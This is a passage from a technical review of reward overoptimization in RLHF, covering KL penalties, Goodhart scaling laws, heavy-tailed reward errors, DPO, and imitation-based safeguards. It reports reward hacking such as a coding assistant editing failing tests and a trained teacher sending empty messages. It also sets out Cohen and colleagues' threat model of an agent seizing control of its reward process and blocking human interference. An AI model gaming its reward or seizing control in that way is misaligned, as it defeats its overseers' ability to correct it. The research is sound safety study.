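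Making the reference safer lowers the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the probability that the reference shows the behaviour. If the reference shows it once in a trillion responses instead of once in a million, a KL limit of 1 nat still allows the trained policy to show it in up to 4.3% of responses. To keep a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses below one in a thousand, the limit must be about 0.006 nats for the whole response. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token reaches 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

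These figures are worst cases. A rare behaviour becomes this common only if the proxy reward strongly favours it, so we also need to know how proxy and true reward diverge in practice.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy. Tracking true reward through many training runs would have taken too many human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

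The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the gold score to the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. With a and b as fitted constants, the gain over the starting policy was

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling,

d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n formula, chosen after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

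Setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero gives a − b · ln d − b = 0, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and falls back to its starting value by 55 nats. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats. Small differences in reward model quality can therefore greatly change how far training can safely go. In the experiments, larger proxy models had smaller values of b, while a hardly changed.

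Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes a fixed share of the optimization, which lowers the constant a but never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers.

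One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest score from a small proxy model was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a much lower gold score. Single prompts are noisy, however, and the top answer among 30,000, which was about potholes, had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

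The results come from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings. The gold model is only a stand-in, so the experiments do not measure any gap between what raters reward and what people want.

### Penalties compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied its strength, they found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle sooner and raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

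The theory predicts the rise in the proxy score. The penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference, because a policy with more would also score higher on the penalized objective. This argument does not involve the true reward, so a penalty can increase the proxy reward gained per nat of divergence without increasing the true reward gained.

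If the finding holds in general, a penalty only determines where on the curve a run settles. A developer could get the same true reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence. The rare-event bound would also be the same, since it depends only on K. Either way, finding the peak requires people or a stronger model to measure true quality.

A penalty is still useful in practice because the policy settles near a final distance from where it started, so the exact stopping time matters less. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run makes the divergence about four times as large. A developer who drops the penalty therefore needs another way to end the run in time, such as a limit on measured divergence or regular checks of true quality.

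Later results suggest that the route a policy takes can matter as well as its distance from the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares a fixed penalty with one that weakens as training proceeds, and with a method that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. The weakening penalty clearly beat the fixed one. Replacing the reference did better still, although in theory it has the same optimum as the weakening penalty at each stage if every earlier stage has converged.

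A KL divergence that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. Divergence grew steadily in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, without immediate collapse. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, similar divergences coincided with severe overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but they tested only those two sizes.

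### The same decline without a reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference data. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), inverts the formula for the KL-penalized optimum and treats β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's implicit reward for response y. Training raises this reward for the response people preferred relative to the one they rejected. The formula includes the reference policy π₀, which some later methods, such as SimPO, leave out.

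In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of three sizes with seven values of β and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As divergence from the reference grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

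The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference for a given β and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. These methods often exploit length, but penalizing it did not eliminate overoptimization.

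DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference data leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The data contains one comparison in which A is preferred to B, one in which B is preferred to A, and none involving C. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. This is true of the reference policy, but also of a policy that gives C a probability of 98% and A and B 1% each.

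In this example the loss contains the reference but does not limit the policy's divergence from it. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained small networks on a single preference between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses would at least have penalized that movement.

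### Setting the budget from the amount of preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments but found no clean formula for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

Their model assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some share s of all possible responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons. They prove that no policy with KL budget K can gain more than

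σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2sM) ) ).

The limit from K follows from the derivation of the KL-penalized optimum. With β = 1, the largest possible value of the penalized objective is ln Z, so for any function f,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(f)].

Let f be the true reward minus its average under the reference, multiplied by a positive number t. For a bell curve, the last term is then t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

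gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 1 nat can therefore improve the true reward by at most 1.4 standard deviations, and 10 nats by at most 4.5, even if the policy knows the true reward perfectly.

M limits K because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be close to ln(sM). If M is 100,000 and s, the share of comparisons that bear on a typical prompt, is 1%, then K should be about 6.9 nats. Ten times as much data would justify only 2.3 nats more.

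To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(ln M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Extra comparisons therefore almost certainly bring sharply diminishing returns.

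The evidence for the budget rule is less direct. The experiments measured the height of the peak, but did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human preferences. Developers also have no simple way to measure s. In the theoretical model, an ideal proxy gives every response its expected true reward, so exceeding the recommended budget brings no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models are not ideal, so exceeding it can lower the true reward.

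### Errors with heavy tails

The bound of σ√(2K) depends on the assumption of a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error that may follow some other distribution. Their result depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Bell curves have light tails, while stock market returns are a familiar example of heavy ones.

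"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy copies the reference nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a response whose reward the proxy enormously overestimates.

Suppose, for example, that the error follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so that its average is 2. If we raise the probability of an error above some threshold t from 1/t² to 1/√t, without otherwise changing the relative probabilities of responses, errors above t still average 2t. They now contribute 2t/√t = 2√t to the average proxy reward.

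| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before | After | Largest increase in any probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 10³ times | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 10⁶ times | 200 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 10⁹ times | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | 10¹² times | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

The gain grows without limit as the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the error is independent of true quality, the true reward doesn't change. Raising β doesn't help, since even β = 1,000 would subtract only 2.7 points from the last policy's gain of 20,000. In the formula for the penalized optimum, the constant Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum. A quantilizer would work because it caps how much each probability can increase, which also bounds the average error.

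The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The researchers think a run with a fixed β is more likely to end with both the reward and the divergence growing very large, in which case true quality might still improve. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a target, as Ziegler's team did. Making the hacks more extreme adds almost no divergence, and the policy can make room for them within the target by giving up quality. They therefore expect true reward to end up close to the reference policy's level.

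The problem extends beyond KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality does, the average true reward returns to its original level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes a worse case, in which proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. This happens when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's.

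### Errors with light tails

Light tails give the opposite result if the error is independent of true quality. Suppose true reward and error are normally distributed with variances v and w. The penalized optimum then raises average true reward by v/β and average error by w/β. True reward makes up a constant share, v/(v + w), of the proxy's gain, and grows without limit as the penalty weakens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this unlimited growth occurs for light-tailed distributions in general, as long as true reward has no upper bound.

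Overoptimization would not occur under these conditions, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which a slight dependence is enough. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored without error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the highest scores belong to ordinary responses with large positive errors. Selecting strongly for the proxy therefore doesn't improve true quality.

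Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find a pattern of this kind in real reward models. They used six recent reward models to score existing sets of 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As a result, the top-scoring response tends to be correct when there are few samples, but is increasingly likely to be wrong as the number of samples grows.

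If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in averages)² / ( 2 · (difference in standard deviations)² ) ).

When the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that happens after about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000 samples. Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that estimates the two distributions from the scores alone. The rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined.

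A KL-penalized policy can decline in the same way. The penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(m/β − g/(2β²)), where m is the average score of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, and g is the variance of wrong answers' scores minus that of correct ones. Suppose m = 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, so g = 1.25. If the reference policy is right half the time, then as the penalty weakens, the optimized policy is right 60% of the time at β = 1.25, 50% at β = 0.625, and 4% at β = 0.31. All the scores here have light tails, so a light-tailed proxy does not guarantee that a weaker penalty is safe.

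### What reward model scores look like

Kwa and his co-authors measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were close to a bell curve for the Pythia-based model on random strings and for Starling on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

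Random samples rarely include texts with extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33. The chat model would write that string with a probability of about exp(−1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise its average score by only about 0.02. A KL penalty works very well against this kind of hack because the chat model almost never produces such gibberish and the reward for it is modest.

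These findings support light tails for ordinary text, but they aren't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and training can search more persistently for a reward model's weak points. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers then trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. As divergence increased, the attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

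### Stricter divergences and bounded rewards

One possible remedy is a stricter measure of distance. Rényi divergences are a family of measures indexed by a number called the order, and higher orders more heavily penalize large increases in the probability of rare responses. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response's probability increases, which a quantilizer limits.

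Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order above 1, a fixed Rényi divergence budget keeps the average proxy reward finite for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for power laws such as the Pareto distribution. In experiments, they made an ordinary proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while preserving the ranking of responses. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. However, all the experiments used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties also constrained the policies more tightly.

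*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the reward distribution is for each prompt, then selects among samples aggressively when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy. This improved results over fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL-penalized optimum makes any response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses can appear in at most about 2.2% of them. A quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats has the same limit. Training that stops short of the optimum, or applies the penalty inexactly, has no such guarantee.

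*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its method, Preference as Reward, replaces the raw score with the strength of the reward model's preference for the policy's response over a reference response. Once the raw score is very high, raising it further adds almost no reward.

The limit has to apply to each response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* warns that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not solve the problem, because a policy can raise the average with a few extreme hacks while barely increasing its KL divergence. Bounds can also distort the goal when large outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward stops falling at some maximum loss has no reason to keep losses from growing far beyond it.

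Bounded rewards also do little to prevent hacks that the reference policy already produces often, such as the coding assistant's test edits, which earned only one extra point.

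## When the reference policy only imitates the trusted one

A KL penalty limits divergence from the reference policy, but the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people whose behaviour the designers trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can stay close to such an imitator while doing things those people would never do. They also argue that training the imitator on more data helps very little.

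### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the person

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality: if two houses are each within a mile of a church, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence does not obey it, and the counterexample from Cohen and colleagues needs only two possible actions. Suppose a careful programmer never edits a failing test, an imitator of the programmer does so with probability 0.5%, and the trained policy is identical to the imitator. Then

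KL(programmer ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats,

KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0,

KL(policy ‖ programmer) = ∞.

A better imitator brings the first figure closer to zero, but the last figure stays infinite if the imitator edits the test even rarely.

The problem remains even if the programmer's probability is slightly above zero. If the programmer edits tests once in a trillion tries, a policy that always edits them is 27.6 nats from the programmer but only 5.3 nats from the imitator. Training an imitator reduces the divergence from the people to the model. This heavily penalizes giving low probability to what people did, but hardly penalizes giving a little probability to things they never do, which reinforcement learning can then make common.

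### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has observed. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Programs gain weight when they predict the data well.

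Suppose such an imitator has watched system administrators until the end of 2029. One program that fits the data is "act as the administrators do". Another is "act as the administrators do until 2030, then do whatever earns the most reward". The two programs make identical predictions up to 2030, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them, and the second has less weight only because it is longer.

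Cohen and colleagues turn this into a general result. Take any event E that has just happened for the first time, and any level of expected reward v below the best achievable. For every program in the imitator's collection, there is a modified version that behaves identically until E and then searches for a policy with an expected reward above v. The modification adds at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

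bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward-based goal, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs the number v · ξ as an input. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

The modified programs together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. For any sequence of later actions, the imitator's probability is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the probability under the reward-seeking policy. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than Δ · ln 2, so

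KL(reward-seeking policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · Δ nats.

(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent seeks reward. The first few reward-seeking actions are improbable under the imitator, but they shift its weight towards programs that predicted them, so later ones add almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent can also copy the imitator, using none of its KL budget, until a suitable event occurs.

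The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that could permanently secure maximal reward by taking control of the process that delivers it and preventing people from interfering. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so K(U) is small. The instruction to search for the highest-scoring plan is also short, even if the resulting strategy for seizing control is very complicated.

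Sampling from the imitator without reinforcement learning would be much less dangerous. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator switches to reward-seeking about once in a million times, while an agent with a budget of 14 nats can switch every time. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the case for plain imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. One argument they reject is that an imitator will learn to pursue goals optimally because optimal behaviour is simpler to describe than human behaviour. They reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of success, so a good predictor can easily tell optimal behaviour from human behaviour.

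### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data matters only because more simple events have already occurred, so the simplest new event is more complex and K(E) is higher.

The KL bound rises slowly as the history gets longer. The event "the history is now t steps long" is always new at step t, and a program can specify t in roughly log₂ t + 2 · log₂ log₂ t bits. Going from a billion steps to ten billion adds about 3.6 bits, which raises the bound by 2.5 nats.

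An agent that can wait may find an opportunity with an even smaller penalty, because some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event may occur long after the agent stops running, but the logarithmic limit applies even to an agent that cannot wait. The researchers draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

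### How far the theorem applies

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so no real system performs it. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They defend the idealization as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that a failure in the ideal case is a warning about systems that approach it. Some researchers also think that neural networks generalize well because they favour simple programs in a similar way. But a real network might give the switching rule much more or much less weight than 2^−Δ.

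Δ is also uncertain, since it depends on the programming language used to measure length. If the extra code took 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 bits and the bound 555 nats. The theorem would then give no reason to doubt a limit of 10 nats on an agent's whole lifetime. But a seemingly strict limit of 0.001 nats per token would add up to 1,000 nats, more than the bound, for an agent that writes a million tokens in one continuous episode.

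Finally, the theorem proves that a reward-seeking policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

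The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, and trained teachers with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The teachers learned to send empty messages. These tend to produce empty replies, which the sentiment model rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could make empty exchanges the norm, and it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. In both cases, it used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, after which the reference model itself predicted more of them.

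GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the first teacher in each pair, with margins of error of 2 to 5 points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against the untrained model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against the untrained model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

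When the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token halved. Silence remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch. If divergence per token determined behaviour, silence would have become rarer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL divergence instead.

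Ten nats can raise to certainty a behavior that occurs in one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers in the training data repeatedly answer a student with silence even that often. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. But they are guessing about the data, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts and blank lines.

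The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a simple, unhelpful behaviour can take over a conversation while incurring only a small initial penalty. But the behaviour was silence, which is simple in itself, not because maximizing reward is simple to describe, and no unprecedented event triggered it. If real teachers were silent often enough, a faulty reward could have produced the same result even with a perfect reference policy. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to adversarial examples, where tiny changes to an image mislead a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, since a strange conversation might look more unusual in summary. A penalty relative to the true trusted policy should account for this without a separate penalty on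 summaries.

### Total variation distance

Another way to measure the distance between two policies is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy close to a good imitator is also close to the person. But Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation makes a worse anchor, even when the reference is perfect.

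When total variation from the reference policy is limited, the best-scoring policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. If a policy raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of that probability to a reward-maximizing action would increase its expected reward without increasing its distance from the reference.

Suppose a trusted programmer repairs the program 90% of the time, asks for advice 10% of the time and never edits the test, but editing the test scores highest. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the optimal policy edits the test 5% of the time. Any finite KL limit would keep that probability at zero. To keep the probability of a catastrophic action below one in a million, the total variation limit would have to be about one in a million, which leaves almost no room to improve on the reference.

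### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL divergence but replacing the imitator with the "pessimistic" one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person it imitates. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as plausible, including itself. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

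If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Write ν for the imitator and μ for the person. Since ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a,

ln( π(a)/ν(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a)/μ(a) ),

and averaging over the actions of the trained policy π gives

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, so it cannot take an action the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as one from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

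*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* tests the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Clients leave if the evidence that their recommendations come from the wrong distribution reaches 100 to 1. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. After 1,000 steps of one run, the remaining models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

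The theory also limits how often the imitator asks. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an infinite lifetime, the expected total is finite. But the limit is extremely loose. If all the models in the travel example start with equal weight, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would permit a question at every step of any realistic lifetime. In practice, the number of questions depends on how quickly the data separates the models.

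The trained policy must also be able to ask for help. Suppose the imitator's action probabilities add up to only 60% at some step, with the other 40% going to asking for help. A policy that always acts is at least ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, from the imitator at that step, and ten such steps use up at least 5.1 nats.

The guarantee also requires that the models considered include the true model of the person, and that α be well below that model's starting weight, which is unknown. Even if both conditions hold, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the group might not cover an important hypothesis about what the person would do.

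The method also restricts useful behaviour. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do a task people couldn't do themselves. Another argues that people can judge results when they can't judge methods. They might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps no human would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept that any penalty against radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for systems that are "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic.

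### Later work on disagreement and novelty

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that can run on existing models. It takes k models, at least s of which are safe, without needing to know which ones. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and computes the probability of that response under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer.

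Suppose two of three models are safe. If a response has a probability of 1% under two models and 10% under the third, the algorithm accepts it a quarter of the time. If two models would never produce it, the algorithm always rejects it. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance across the safest s models, so R plays much the same role as 1/q does for a quantilizer.

The method needs several safe models whose outputs overlap. If they overlap enough for each attempt to succeed 10% of the time, the algorithm needs 44 attempts to answer 99% of prompts, which raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their experiments use synthetic distributions and image generation, so they do not show how well the method would work as an anchor for reinforcement learning.

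Other work drops the imitator and has the agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts alone in states that resemble those it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) search for cautious but plausible hypotheses about the world and use them to bound the probability of harm, so that a guardrail could reject dangerous actions.

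In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the reasoning behind the 2024 theorem to make an agent cautious. Their agent receives real rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. For any simple event that has never happened, the agent must assign non-negligible probability to a world that behaves normally until the event and then gives −L forever. If that probability is p, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1).

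With a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit of complexity in the event doubles the required L. It also doubles the limit that Ebtekar and Cohen prove on how often the agent hands over control for safety. They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor or better, almost all of the time.

The agent is still not computable, and it treats harmless and dangerous novelty the same way. It may be unable to achieve results that no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

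## Penalties on outcomes instead of actions

A KL penalty compares actions, not outcomes. Even if the trusted policy imitated careful people perfectly, an agent whose actions stayed close to that policy's at every step could still end up in situations that the policy avoids. Two groups of methods measure outcomes instead. Occupancy penalties compare how often two policies visit each state. Impact regularizers compare the world after an action with the world as it would otherwise have been.

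### Small differences that add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated insulin pump. A policy sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes based on the patient's glucose level. The true reward reflects the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. The reference policy imitates a conventional controller. A policy trained on the proxy tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so the two are close in their actions, but over time the small shortfalls push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

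Almost any penalty on actions has this weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues consider penalties that average some divergence between action probabilities over time. They prove that, however the designer scales such a penalty, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalized score while lowering the true reward. Their construction includes a good state and a bad state, and the proxy ranks the bad one higher. If the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of slipping permanently from the good state to the bad one, and another policy has a 2% chance, the two differ by only 0.004 nats per step, but the share of time in the good state falls from a half to a third. If both policies slip a tenth as often and the agent runs ten times longer, the divergence shrinks to 0.0004 nats per step, but the share of time in the good state falls by the same amount.

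The proof relies on averaging over steps. If the designer instead adds up the KL divergence over the whole episode, discounting later steps in the same way as the reward, the total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two policies' patterns of visits. So a budget for the whole episode, which Cohen and colleagues recommend for other reasons, also limits the change in outcomes. The limit is imprecise, though, because differences that don't matter, such as which of two identical syringes the agent picks up, also count toward the budget.

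### Occupancy measures and chi-squared divergence

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(state s and action a at step t) ].

The sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the term after it equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step, and 0 otherwise. The average reward per step is then

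Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a).

This holds for every reward function R, including one nobody has managed to write down. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence. Writing μ₀ for the reference policy's occupancy measure,

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀ = E_μ[ μ/μ₀ ] − 1.

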